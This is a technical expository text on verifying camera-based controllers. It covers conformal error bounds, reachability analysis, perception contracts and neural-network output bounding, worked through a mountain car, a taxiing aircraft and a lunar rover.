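The runs used to choose the regions can't also be used to set the bounds. A search over thousands of partitions picks one that fits its own runs unusually well, so those runs are no longer exchangeable with a new one. For one test system, Geng and colleagues used 500 runs for the search and another 1,500 for the bounds.

Some boxes contain no calibration data. The method merges each of them with the neighbouring box that has the lowest bound. The theorem still holds despite this incautious choice, because it concerns new runs from the same source as the calibration runs, and those hardly ever enter the empty boxes. However, no image supports the bound in those boxes.

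Regions also make the reachability computation harder. When the computed set straddles a boundary, different parts of it have different error limits, so the tool must split the set into branches and follow each one. The number of branches can grow exponentially. If it exceeds a maximum B, the method groups branches whose midpoints are close together and replaces each group with one Taylor model that encloses all its members. It does this by averaging the members' polynomials and widening the error interval until every member fits. The result is still sound because no reachable state is lost, but it is larger.

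### Results for a mountain car and a racing car

Geng and colleagues compared the method with time-based bounds, which vary with the time step instead of the state. They computed those bounds with a technique from Cleaveland and colleagues (2024), who combine the weighted errors from each run into one score. This avoids the 3,999 runs that a separate bound for every step would require. Time-based bounds suit some machines, such as Lin and colleagues' lunar rover, whose error limit grows for as long as it drives in the dark.

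The hill-climbing car comes from Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The racing car takes a corner using 21 lidar rays, and its controller always steers 15 degrees left or right. Both systems had 2,000 runs for calibration and 2,000 for testing, with α = 0.05. The table compares the smallest total sets each method achieved.

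| System and bounds | Total size of the reachable sets | Verification time (hours) | Test runs inside the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 7 regions | 4.360 | 256 | 95.2% |
| Mountain Car, time-based | 5.508 | 48 | 94.2% |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 213 | 97.5% |
| Racing car, time-based | 2.469 m² | 196 | 94.6% |

For Mountain Car, the size is the sum of the widths of the position intervals over 90 steps. Using regions reduces this sum by 21% but makes verification take five times as long. With only two regions, the sum was about 9.5, far larger than with time-based bounds, but with four or more it was smaller.

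In Waite and colleagues' earlier experiments on the same problem, the widest reachable set with one bound for the whole track was 0.939, about half the length of the track. Seven regions of equal size reduced it to 0.203, and seven optimised regions to 0.115. Adding regions did not always help when their boundaries were badly placed. Four equal regions gave 0.230, but five gave 0.520.

For the racing car, the total area shrank by only half a percent. The smallest verified distance to a wall rose from 19.8 to 21.0 centimetres, which is a more useful gain because safety depends on that distance. The region-based bounds also covered 97.5% of the test runs when 95% would have been enough. Geng and colleagues think the extra coverage probably comes from the union bound, which counts a run twice if it breaks the limits in two regions. A method that avoided this double counting could use smaller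 bounds.

For this car, merging more branches made verification faster but could reduce the guaranteed distance from the wall. With at most 25 branches, verification took 49 hours and guaranteed only 9 centimetres. With 100 branches, it took 109 hours and guaranteed 21 centimetres. With 500, it took 336 hours and did not improve the distance, because the car passes closest to the wall before the branches have multiplied.

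### The calibration runs belong to one controller

All these bounds come from runs of the closed loop under the controller being verified. A different controller takes the machine to different places and so changes the camera images. Suppose engineers calibrate on an aircraft that keeps tightly to the centreline, then lower its gains to make the ride smoother. The aircraft now drifts closer to the runway's edge, where the network tends to make larger errors and the old runs contain few images. Runs with the new gains are not exchangeable with the old ones, so the bound's guarantee no longer applies and the engineers have to collect new runs, which is awkward if they are using verification to help tune the controller.

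A change in conditions has the same effect. In the Mountain Car test, Geng and colleagues blurred the images, including those in the calibration runs, and the bounds held even though the network had never seen blur in training. This shows that a network may work outside its training conditions without invalidating the bound, but not that a bound calibrated on clear images would hold under blur, and there is no reason why it should.

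Waite and colleagues list as future work both calibrating on runs from a different, exploratory controller and carrying a guarantee from a simulator over to a real machine. Robust conformal prediction is a partial answer. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses it to monitor systems while they run. The method keeps the old calibration data but chooses a more cautious bound, assuming that the new distribution of runs lies within a stated distance ε of the old one. Someone still has to justify ε, and for a new controller or a first winter of operation that may be as hard as collecting new data.

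Someone with 2,000 closed-loop runs could also count failures instead of using error bounds. If none of the runs failed, the failure probability would be below 0.15% with 95% confidence, much lower than the 5% in these experiments. Counting failures is simpler and usually gives a tighter bound when the goal is only to estimate the probability that the next run is safe, under the same controller and conditions. Waite and colleagues argue that purely statistical verification can't use what engineers know about the dynamics. Reachable sets cover combinations of starting state, error and disturbance that no recorded run contained, as long as each stays within its limits. This is an advantage only if there is reason to expect such combinations.

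### Starting from the error the loop can tolerate

An engineer can also work in the reverse order, first computing how large an error the loop can tolerate and then testing whether the perception system stays within that limit. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) did something similar for controller design in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They worked out the tolerable error of a learned perception module and used it to guide the collection of training data.

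The cart on the rail fails if it gets 0.25 metres from the middle. With gain k = 2 and wind drift of at most d̄ = 0.4 metres per second, the earlier bound on its distance from the middle, ē + d̄/k, stays within that limit only if ē is at most 0.05 metres. This requirement is usable, but it is strict because it applies everywhere on the rail.

Letting the requirement vary with position relaxes it a great deal. Suppose the controller updates every 0.1 seconds. From a position x to the right of the middle, the worst next position is 0.8x + 0.2|e| + 0.04, and it stays below 0.25 if

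|e| < 1.05 − 4x

An error of one metre is harmless in the middle because the next measurement can correct it in time. Near the limit, the tolerance shrinks to 0.05 metres. If every step satisfies this condition and the matching one on the left, the cart never fails.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, worked this out for camera-based systems in 2022. They divide the state space into cells and handle each cell in three steps:

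1. Fit a linear function from the true values to the network's outputs. This captures any systematic bias, so that the set of allowed outputs is centred where the outputs actually fall.
2. Find the smallest distance from that centre to any output that would make the controller break the safety requirement at the next step. An optimisation solver searches over all states in the cell, and the allowed radius is slightly less than the distance it finds.
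3. Collect at least 300 images from the cell and measure what share of the network's outputs fall within the radius. Hsieh and colleagues call this share the precision.

The first two steps produce a set of allowed outputs for every state. The loop is safe by construction if the outputs stay in these sets, and the team confirmed this by running a program checker on the controller's C code. Only the third step is statistical. A sample of 300 images gives 90% confidence that the true precision is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured precision.

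The method was tested on a simulated electric car that keeps its lane with a well-known lane-detection network, and on a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. Smaller cells gave higher precision, and with the smallest size, precision exceeded 90% in several cells. Smaller cells help because each cell has to use a single tolerance for its whole range. In the cart example, a cell that runs from 0.1 to 0.2 metres has to use the tolerance at its far end, 0.25 metres. If that cell is split in half, the inner half can allow 0.45 metres.

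A low precision score can come from the safety requirement as well as from the camera, so both are worth checking before retraining a network. Hsieh and colleagues found precision close to zero when the car was in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead, which is about the safest state there is. The cause was their requirement that the distance from the ideal path never increase. For a cart without wind, that requirement would limit the error to |x|, which allows no error at the exact middle. When they required only that the car stay inside a fixed boundary, the problem in the middle disappeared. Precision stayed low where the car was far to one side and pointing outward, which is a dangerous state.

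Precision is measured per image. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading it as the probability that the system is safe, because their test images were spread evenly over states and conditions, and real driving does not cover these evenly. Unlike calibration runs, evenly spread images do not depend on the controller if the estimator has no memory, so an engineer who changes a gain can recompute the allowed radii and reuse the same images.

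These sets of allowed outputs are called perception contracts, and later work uses them in reverse. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned a function that takes the perception system's output and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. A quadcopter whose controller used this set landed safely on its pad, while a version without it failed. Miao and colleagues apply the same idea to their simulated car. Because the car doesn't know its true state, it can use its contract to find which states might have produced the output it has just received.

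Miao and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, on about 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states. Sampling the network several times for one output gives a set of candidate states. The correction then picks the riskiest candidate, such as the one closest to the car in front, and the controller treats it as the true state. The car stays safe if the true state is among the candidates and any command that is safe for a riskier state is also safe for a less risky one. The corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

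Coverage is again the weak point. In scenarios outside the training data, the candidate set contained the true state for 91.2% of the samples. If errors were independent, the chance that ten sets in a row would all contain the true state would be about 40%. Yet 42 of the 54 test scenarios, each much longer than ten images, ended safely with the correction switched on. Many of the misses must have been harmless, or confined to a few bad scenarios. We could not have predicted the number of safe scenarios from the coverage rate, and neither figure guarantees that the next drive will be safe.

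## An exact solution: a taxiing aircraft

Once the controller is fixed, the hard step in computing the unsafe states is evaluating the closed-loop Hamiltonian,

H = min over d and e of ∇V(x,t) · h(x, d, e)

A grid solver needs H at every grid point and every time step. With a million points and a few hundred steps, it must solve hundreds of millions of small minimisation problems. Lin and colleagues call this the central obstacle in verifying perception-based controllers. An H that is too low only makes the analysis conservative, but one that is too high can make it unsound.

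For some controllers, the minimisation has an exact answer. If the controller is a finite table of commands, the solver can try every entry that the permitted errors could select. If the controller is a simple formula, a short argument may show which error is worst.

Such arguments usually show that the worst input is an extreme one. *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (2024) uses this fact for systems whose rate of change is affine in the command. In that setting, trying only the extreme commands is still sound for other systems, because the command is chosen to maximize the value, and a maximum over fewer options cannot be higher. The same shortcut is unsafe for an adversary who chooses errors to minimize the value, because a minimum over fewer errors can be too high. A verifier therefore has to prove that the worst error is an extreme one before ignoring the rest.

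### The steering formula and its units

The proof for the taxiing aircraft takes a few lines. As before, the aircraft moves sideways at v sin θ and along the runway at v cos θ, with v = 5 m/s, and turns at the rate u = tan(a·p̂_x + b·θ̂), with a = −0.013 and b = −0.44. Both gains are negative, so the aircraft turns left when it appears to be right of the centreline or pointing right.

The tangent comes from the geometry of the wheels. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), the controller chooses a steering angle φ, which changes the heading at a rate of (v/L)·tan φ, where v is the speed and L is the distance between the front and back wheels. Since v is 5 metres per second and L is 5 metres, the turn rate in radians per second is tan φ.

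Katz and colleagues give the first gain as −0.74, as do Chakraborty and Bansal, who state that they measure heading in degrees. The controller is the same, since 0.74 degrees is 0.013 radians. The second gain converts one angle into another, so it has the same value in either unit.

Mixing the units can make the aircraft steer the wrong way. With a gain of −0.74 and angles in radians, an aircraft 3 metres right of the centreline gets the command tan(−2.22), which is about +1.3, so it turns hard away from the centreline. Chakraborty and Bansal print the sine and cosine in the dynamics the wrong way round. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, the follow-up by Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), has them in the right place.

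### Finding the worst errors

Write β₁, β₂ and β₃ for the three components of ∇V, which measure how fast the value rises with p_x, p_y and θ. Let the position error e_x be at most ē_x in size and the heading error e_θ at most ē_θ. The case study has no wind, so the Hamiltonian is the minimum over the two errors of

β₁·v sin θ + β₂·v cos θ + β₃·tan(a(p_x + e_x) + b(θ + e_θ))

The errors appear only in the last term. The tangent rises steadily as its argument goes from −π/2 to π/2, so the adversary only has to push the argument as far as possible in one direction:

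1. If β₃ is positive, the last term is smallest when the argument is smallest, so the adversary makes a·e_x and b·e_θ as negative as it can.
2. If β₃ is negative, the last term is smallest when the argument is largest, so the adversary makes both products as positive as it can.
3. If β₃ is zero, the errors have no effect on H.

In one formula each, the worst errors are

e_x* = −sign(β₃a)·ē_x

e_θ* = −sign(β₃b)·ē_θ

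where the sign function is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. For an aircraft near the right edge and pointing outward, β₃ is negative, because turning further outward reduces the margin. Both gains are negative too, so both products are positive and both worst errors are negative. The aircraft then appears to be further left, and to point further left, than it really does.

Lin and colleagues print "sin" in these two formulas where the derivation requires the sign function. Code that followed the printed version would be unsound. Suppose β₃ is −5 metres per radian, a plausible value near the edge. Then β₃a and its sine are both about 0.065, so the adversary would use only 6.5% of the allowed position error. If β₃ is −10, the sine of β₃b is negative, so the heading error would push the aircraft back toward the centreline.

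Substituting the worst errors gives the exact Hamiltonian:

H = β₁·v sin θ + β₂·v cos θ + β₃·tan(a·p_x + b·θ − sign(β₃)·r), with r = |a|·ē_x + |b|·ē_θ

The error box affects the result only through r, the most that the permitted errors can shift the steering angle. Misreading the heading by 0.1 radians shifts the steering as much as misreading the position by 3.4 metres, and this ratio is the same for errors of any size. Including a crosswind of up to w metres per second would only subtract |β₁|·w from H, because the wind and the errors act in separate terms.

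The proof requires the argument of the tangent to stay between −π/2 and π/2, or about ±1.57. Without errors, the argument never exceeds 0.36 in absolute value on Lin and colleagues' grid. Position errors alone would have to reach about 93 metres to violate the condition.

Monotonicity gives an exact answer here because the argument applies to one state at a time. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) explains that an earlier method for the same aircraft applied monotonicity to whole cells of states. That method combined the highest heading in a cell with the highest steering angle in the same cell. The controller responds to a high heading with a low steering angle, so the two rarely occur together, and the computed set was too large.

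### A calculation by hand

Take an aircraft 8 metres right of the centreline and parallel to it. With a perfect estimate, its turn rate is

tan(−0.013 × 8) = tan(−0.104) ≈ −0.104 rad/s

so it turns left, back toward the centreline. Now suppose the network misreads the position by −2 metres and the heading by −0.1 radians. These sizes are illustrative and do not come from measurements of the real network. The controller receives 6 metres and −0.1 radians, and the turn rate becomes

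tan(−0.013 × 6 + 0.44 × 0.1) = tan(−0.034) ≈ −0.034 rad/s

The corrective turn is a third of what it should be. The heading error accounts for more of the loss (0.044) than the position error (0.026).

If the same misreadings persist, the aircraft comes to rest, in the sideways direction, where the commanded turn is zero. That happens 5.4 metres right of the centreline: 2 metres because of the position error and 3.4 because of the heading error. For constant worst-case errors in general, the resting distance is

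r/|a| = ē_x + (b/a)·ē_θ ≈ ē_x + 34·ē_θ

with ē_θ in radians. This is the counterpart of the bound ē + d̄/k for the cart on a rail. The aircraft leaves the runway if the resting distance is beyond 10 metres. A 10-metre position error would be enough by itself, and so would a heading error of 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees.

The formula also gives a good estimate for a 20-second run. Under the small-angle approximation (sin θ ≈ θ and tan φ ≈ φ), an aircraft that starts on the centreline covers 99.9% of the distance to its resting point in 20 seconds. With these gains, it should therefore be safe as long as ē_x + 34·ē_θ stays below about 10 metres.

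### The computed result

Lin and colleagues solved the full problem with *hj_reachability*, an open-source Python package that solves Hamilton-Jacobi equations on a grid. Their grid has 101 points for each of the three state variables:

| Variable | Range | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centreline, p_x | −11 to 11 m | 0.22 m |
| Distance along the runway, p_y | 100 to 250 m | 1.5 m |
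| Heading error, θ | −0.49 to 0.49 rad | 0.0098 rad |

Computing each value function over a 20-second horizon took at most 2 seconds on one graphics processor. The minimisation over errors is exact, but the value function is still a numerical approximation, both at the grid points and between them.

The aircraft starts on the centreline, 100 metres down the runway and pointing straight ahead. This state is safe up to an error coverage of 0.9968, where coverage is the share of individual errors on the test images, not of whole runs. At a coverage of 0.997, the original gains fail.

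In a set of 10,000 test images, the difference between those two figures would be only two images for each kind of error. At this end of the distribution, the limits depend on a handful of the network's worst mistakes, so another set of test images could easily move the point of failure. The verdict can change abruptly because an aircraft that starts on the centreline stays on the runway while the resting distance is below 10 metres, but once it is above that, constant errors will eventually drive the aircraft off the runway from any starting point.

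The value doesn't change with p_y, the distance along the runway, because the controller doesn't use p_y, the failure set doesn't depend on it, and the error box is the same everywhere. β₂ is therefore zero, and a two-variable grid of about 10,000 points would have been enough.

Chakraborty and Bansal computed an unsafe set for the same aircraft using the real network, which they ran on a simulated camera image rendered at every grid point. Their unsafe set changed with p_y as different stretches of the runway came into view. It was also larger on the right of the centreline than on the left, because the camera is on the right wing and has a narrower view of the runway from that side. The error box leaves out both effects, so its unsafe set is the same at every p_y and symmetric about the centreline.

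Chakraborty and Bansal's analysis took about 6.5 hours, mostly to render images and run the network, and it applies to one network under one set of conditions. The analysis with the error box takes seconds and covers any network, in any light, whose errors stay inside the box, including a network under deliberate attack through its images. An intermediate approach is to replace the camera with a generative model, as Katz and colleagues did and as Akinwande and colleagues still do for this aircraft in 2026.

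### Choosing gains by their verified margin

Computing a value function takes only 2 seconds, so an engineer can compute one for each of many controllers and pick the safest. Trying every combination of 50 values of a and 50 values of b would take less than an hour and a half. Lin and colleagues propose scoring a controller either by its value at a chosen starting state or by the volume of its safe set. The first score is the closest the aircraft comes to the runway's edge in the worst case, in metres.

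They mapped the first score over a range of gains at a coverage of 0.997. The original pair of gains lies in the unsafe region, but other pairs keep the aircraft on the runway under the same errors. Better gains can therefore make up for some perception error without changing the network. With a high cross-track gain (a large |a|), the aircraft over-corrects when its position estimate is wrong and swings off the runway. With a high heading gain (a large |b|), it drifts off while its estimates show it aligned with the centreline.

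A small-angle approximation explains both. Since ṗ_x ≈ vθ, differentiating once more and substituting the steering law without errors gives

p̈_x ≈ −|b|·ṗ_x − v|a|·p_x

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction, where the cross-track gain sets the stiffness and the heading gain sets the friction. With the original gains, the aircraft returns to the centreline with almost no overshoot. With four times the cross-track gain and the same heading gain, it overshoots by about 22% of its initial distance from the centreline. An adversary can exploit this overshoot by reversing the errors at the end of each swing. Over 20 seconds, this takes the aircraft about 1.6 times as far from the centreline as constant errors would.

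Too much heading gain causes the opposite problem, because the controller then mainly keeps the *estimated* heading at zero. If the heading estimate is wrong by 0.15 radians, the aircraft holds a true heading of about 0.15 radians and moves sideways at 0.75 metres per second. The position term opposes this drift, but it is weak compared with the heading term, and the aircraft may leave the runway before it grows large enough. In the formula for the resting distance, quadrupling b raises the contribution of each radian of heading error from 34 metres to 135.

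The table uses the same approximation to compare three controllers under two illustrative error boxes. Each entry is the farthest the adversary can take the aircraft from the centreline within 20 seconds when the aircraft starts on the centreline and points along it.

| Gains | Errors up to 3 m and 0.02 rad | Errors up to 1 m and 0.15 rad |
|---|---|---|
| Original: a = −0.013, b = −0.44 | 3.7 m | 6.1 m |
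| Cross-track gain × 4: a = −0.052, b = −0.44 | 4.9 m | 3.5 m |
| Heading gain × 4: a = −0.013, b = −1.76 | 3.0 m | 11.1 m (off the runway) |

The best gains depend on whether the network's error is mostly in position or in heading. The high cross-track gain is the worst of the three when position error dominates but the best when heading error dominates, because a stronger pull toward the centreline limits the drift. An engineer therefore needs the network's error limits before tuning the gains, and a retrained network may need different gains.

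The horizon also affects the ranking. The high heading gain looks best in the first column partly because it makes the aircraft respond slowly. Given more time, the same errors would take that aircraft 5.7 metres from the centreline, farther than either of the others. A search that scores controllers over 20 seconds will favour those that respond slowly, so the top-ranked controller's value is worth recomputing over a longer horizon.

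A search over gains also has to recheck the condition on the tangent. With a cross-track gain of −0.13, ten times the original, the tangent's argument can pass π/2 near the edge of the grid even without any errors. The formulas for the worst errors no longer hold there, and a solver that kept using them could report a margin that does not exist.

If no pair of gains leaves a positive margin, the perception system has to improve. Chakraborty and colleagues kept the gains and retrained the vision network on images from the unsafe states they had found. They caution that retraining can introduce new failures, so each new network needs a new analysis.

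## Bounding a neural-network controller: a lunar rover

The exact solution for the taxiing aircraft relied on a steering formula whose output always increases with its argument. A neural network usually lacks this property, and a numerical search for its worst error is not reliable enough for a sound result.

For such controllers, Lin and colleagues compute limits on the command instead of searching for the worst error. For each state x, they find numbers u_low(x) and u_high(x), one pair for each control input, such that

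u_low(x) ≤ π(x + e) ≤ u_high(x) for every e in the error set

The commands between these limits form a box U(x), and the solver minimises over the box:

H_box = min over d and over u in U(x) of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

The network no longer appears in the minimisation. Suppose the only control input is a turn rate, and β₃ is the rate at which the value rises with heading. The solver then uses u_low(x) where β₃ is positive and u_high(x) where β₃ is negative.

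H_box cannot exceed H, because the box contains every command that a permitted error can cause. The box may also contain other commands, in which case H_box may be lower than H.

### Why a Hamiltonian that is too low is still sound

The proof compares two adversaries. The first chooses errors, as before. The second picks the command directly from U(x). Both choose the disturbance.

1. Whatever error the first adversary chooses at state x, the resulting command lies in U(x).
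2. The second adversary can issue the same commands at the same moments, so it can reproduce every trajectory that the first can cause.
3. The second adversary may have other trajectories to choose from as well, so the smallest margin it can reach is the same or lower. Its value function V_box, which the solver computes from H_box, is therefore never above V.
4. If a state is truly unsafe, V is zero or less there, and so is V_box. The computed unsafe set contains the true one.

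*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison for systems with unknown dynamics. It builds a lower bound on H from recorded trajectories and shows that the real system acts as a weaker adversary than the one assumed in the calculation.

The conclusion holds for any lower bound on H, whether or not it comes from a box. Both value functions equal l(x) at the horizon. Suppose that, as the solver works backward in time, the lower function rises until it touches V at some state. The gap between them has its minimum, zero, at that state, so their gradients are equal there. Over the next small step backward, the lower Hamiltonian adds no more to its function than H adds to V, so the lower function cannot cross V. This argument does not apply at kinks, where value functions have no gradient, but a theorem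 called the comparison principle covers those points. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for using it: both problems must have the same values at the final time and at the edges of the region.

A best guess at H gives no such protection. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (Liu, Cho and Choi, 2026) tests both options on a two-variable system with unknown parameters. The computed safe sets stayed inside the true ones when they were based on a lower bound on H, but included unsafe states when they were based on the average parameter estimate with no allowance for uncertainty.

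Using a lower bound makes the certified set smaller. If H_box is too low by at most ε everywhere, the value falls by at most ε for each second of the horizon. In one of Oh and colleagues' experiments, the method certified 70% of the truly safe states when the safety factor in the bound was 5.48, and 49% when it was 8.02.

### How a verifier bounds a network's output

A network verifier is a program that computes proven limits on a network's output over a whole set of inputs. Lin and colleagues used α,β-CROWN. It placed first among 13 tools in the latest annual contest, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The central method of α,β-CROWN comes from *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

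At a given state x, the estimate can lie anywhere in a box centred on x. The network passes the estimate through several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums and then usually applies a ReLU, a function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The weighted sums are linear and easy to bound. A ReLU is also linear if its input has the same sign over the whole box, but it is harder to bound if its input z can have either sign.

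If z can range from −m to n, with m and n positive, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ n(z + m)/(m + n)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. (It has nothing to do with the failure probability α in conformal prediction.)

To find a lower limit on the command, the verifier works from the output back to the input. It replaces each difficult ReLU in the last hidden layer with its lower line if the ReLU's weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. It then writes the inputs of that layer in terms of the layer before, and repeats both steps until only the estimate remains. The result is a linear function of the estimate that never exceeds the network's output in the box. The minimum of this function over the box, which lies at a corner, is the lower limit.

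A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to bound by hand:

u = ReLU(x̂ + 0.5) − ReLU(x̂ − 0.5) − 0.5

This network returns estimates between −0.5 and 0.5 unchanged and clips all others to those limits. If the true state is 0 and the error can be as large as 1, x̂ ranges from −1 to 1 and the true range of u is −0.5 to 0.5.

The crudest method bounds each ReLU separately. The first lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so u lies between −1 and 1. This range is too wide because it ignores that both ReLUs receive the same estimate. The straight lines keep that link:

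u ≥ α(x̂ + 0.5) − 0.25(x̂ + 1) − 0.5

With α = 0, the right-hand side can still be as low as −1. With α = 0.25, the terms in x̂ cancel and the limit is −0.625 for every estimate. The verifier finds good slopes by repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that raises the limit.

Branching removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into two cases, based on the sign of the second ReLU's input, x̂ − 0.5. If that input is negative, the second ReLU is zero and u is at least −0.5. If it is positive, both ReLUs are linear and u is exactly 0.5. The lower of the two results, −0.5, is the true minimum. The upper limit improves in the same way, from 1 to 0.625 and then to 0.5.

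In larger networks, the condition that defines a case can involve many inputs. The β in the tool's name stands for multipliers that build this condition into the linear bound. Wang and colleagues prove that every slope from 0 to 1 and every non-negative multiplier gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time and still return a sound answer. Splitting every difficult ReLU would make the answer exact, but each split can double the number of cases. A network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons each could need up to 2²⁵⁶ cases.

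Rounding leaves a small gap in the proof. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks compute with a limited number of digits. Widening U(x) slightly can account for the rounding error.

### What the box costs

Using the box does not change the Hamiltonian if the controller has a single output that enters the dynamics linearly and the limits are tight, meaning that some permitted error produces each limit. For a vehicle steered by its turn rate, the command u contributes β₃·u to the Hamiltonian. This term is linear in u, so it is smallest at one end of the interval. Some permitted error produces the command at that end, so H_box equals H.

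If the network is continuous, as ReLU networks are, U(x) contains exactly the commands that errors can cause, because the command passes through every value between u_low and u_high as the error moves from the value that gives u_low to the value that gives u_high. The dynamics then don't have to be linear in the command.

With two outputs, the box can be much too large. Suppose an error e between −1 and 1 changes the speeds of a robot's two wheels by e and −e, and the gradient with respect to the two speeds is (1, 1), as it might be for a robot that has to get off a railway crossing. The true contribution to the Hamiltonian is e − e = 0 for every error. The box lets each speed vary independently, so it includes the case where both wheels slow by 1, and the minimum over the box is −2. If the gap were this large everywhere, it could reduce the computed margin by up to 10 units over a 5-second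 horizon.

How much the box loosens the bound depends on the direction of the gradient. With gradient (1, −1), which rewards turning one way, the true contribution is 2e, and its minimum is −2, the same as for the box.

Lin and colleagues suggest replacing the box with a convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the possible commands. If the quantity being minimized is linear in the commands, its minimum over the exact convex hull is the same as over the commands themselves. Bounding a few combinations of outputs, as well as each output separately, takes less computation. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, describe how the same kind of linear bounds can produce a shape with flat sides in any directions the user chooses. For the two wheels, also bounding the sum of the speeds brings the minimum back to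 0.

In a real problem, the gradient varies from state to state and changes as the solver works backward, so computing a limit in the exact direction of every gradient would require running the verifier throughout the solve. A fixed box or a fixed set of directions requires only one round of verification beforehand.

### Driving in the dark

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rover inspired by *Endurance*, a NASA concept for long drives on the Moon, including at night. The rover tracks its position by visual odometry, which estimates movement by comparing successive camera images and becomes less accurate in low light. Switching on the headlights resets the error to zero in their model but uses a lot of energy.

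After t′ seconds in the dark, each position coordinate can be wrong by up to 0.1t′ metres and the heading by up to 0.02t′ radians. After five seconds, these limits are half a metre and about 6 degrees. The rover moves at 1 metre per second, its controller sets only the turn rate, and it fails if it hits an obstacle.

The study compares two controllers. The first is a planner that uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a path ahead and carries out the first command. Its commands are stored on a grid, so Lin and colleagues could find the limits by checking every entry that the permitted errors could select. The second is a neural network trained to imitate the planner, and they used α,β-CROWN to find its limits.

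They computed the limits on a grid with 100 points for each of four variables: two position coordinates, heading and time in the dark. This took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. That rate, roughly 55,000 grid points per second, leaves little time for branching at each point. Solving for the value function on the same grid took about 20 seconds. Handling errors between grid points is a separate question.

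The limits depend on the controller and the error set but not on the failure set, so the same limits can be used for several safety questions. They must be recomputed for each new network. Trying 2,500 networks this way would take about 52 days, so a search like the one over the taxiing aircraft's gains is impractical here.

The network's unsafe sets were consistently larger than the planner's. Lin and colleagues give two reasons:

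- The network imitates the planner imperfectly, so it may steer into obstacles that the planner would avoid.
- The limits from α,β-CROWN are loose, so some of the states labelled unsafe may be safe.

The first cause requires better training, and the second requires better verification. The shape of the box is not a cause, because the rover has only one control input and it enters linearly. An engineer could therefore separate the two causes by giving the verifier more time. Any part of the unsafe set that disappears as the limits tighten was a false alarm, and whatever remains when the limits are tight comes from the network.

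Training can also make a network easier to bound. Chaudhury and colleagues ran a fast verifier during training and penalised large computed reachable sets. They compared a strong penalty with a weak one on a simulated vehicle similar to the rover. The two networks drove almost identically, but the strong penalty produced much tighter computed sets.

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) instead computes bounds while the machine is running. It assumes an attacker can alter each pixel of the camera image by a limited amount. At every step, the system bounds what the estimator could have returned for the unaltered image, and overrides the controller if any state consistent with those bounds could become unsafe. On the taxiing aircraft, each step took about 0.03 seconds. This method doesn't need to bound the controller at every state in advance, but it must be allowed to override the controller,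 whereas Lin and colleagues certify the controller as it is.

### Comparison with random simulation

Lin and colleagues also looked for the planner's unsafe states by random simulation. From each grid state, they simulated 10,000 drives with uniformly sampled errors and recorded the smallest margin. The estimates stabilized after 1,000 drives, but the simulations still missed many of the unsafe states identified by reachability analysis. The planner's Hamiltonian was exact, so loose bounds could not have caused the analysis to label these states unsafe by mistake. The analysis also produced specific sequences of errors that end in a collision.

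Random testing can miss a collision because random errors tend to cancel, and the collision may require errors that persist in one direction. Suppose a drive has 50 steps and draws a new error at each step, independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The average error over the drive then has a standard deviation of about 0.08. The lowest average would typically be about −0.26 in 1,000 such drives and about −0.31 in 10,000. An adversary can hold the error at −1 throughout, but an engineer who saw the lowest average change so little with ten times as many drives might wrongly conclude that the search had found the worst case.

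Visual odometry adds up small movements, so a mistake in one step carries over into every later position estimate, and errors that persist in one direction are quite plausible. If real errors were instead independent from step to step, the missed collisions would be extremely rare, and the random estimate might be more useful.

### When to switch on the headlights

The reachability analysis also shows how long the rover can safely drive in the dark. Lin and colleagues derive the rule in three steps:

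1. Compute the backward reachable tube for a rover that keeps its lights on, so that the estimation error is always zero. Call this set B₀.
2. Use B₀ as the failure set in place of the obstacles.
3. With the growing error, compute for each state the earliest time at which the adversary can bring the rover into B₀. This is the longest that the lights can safely stay off.

The failure set B₀ must include more than the obstacles, because switching on the lights may come too late to prevent a collision. Suppose the rover can turn at no more than 1 radian per second, and its tightest turn has a radius of 1 metre. If it is less than 0.73 metres from the edge of a round obstacle with a 1-metre radius and heading straight for the centre, it will collide even if it knows its exact position and turns as hard as it can. B₀ therefore includes such states.

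The estimate is exact when the lights go off, so the rover can look up the allowed time for that state and then needs only a clock. It switches the lights back on shortly before the time runs out. The rover is still outside B₀ at that point, so the controller can steer safely with a perfect estimate, and the rover can look up a new allowed time. If that time is zero, the lights stay on.

The cart on a rail makes it possible to work out such an allowance by hand. With gain 2, wind drift of up to 0.4 metres per second and perfect sensing, it never reaches its limit of 0.25 metres from inside, so B₀ is simply the failure set. If its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in the dark, the worst-case motion to the right is

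ẋ = −2x + 0.2t′ + 0.4

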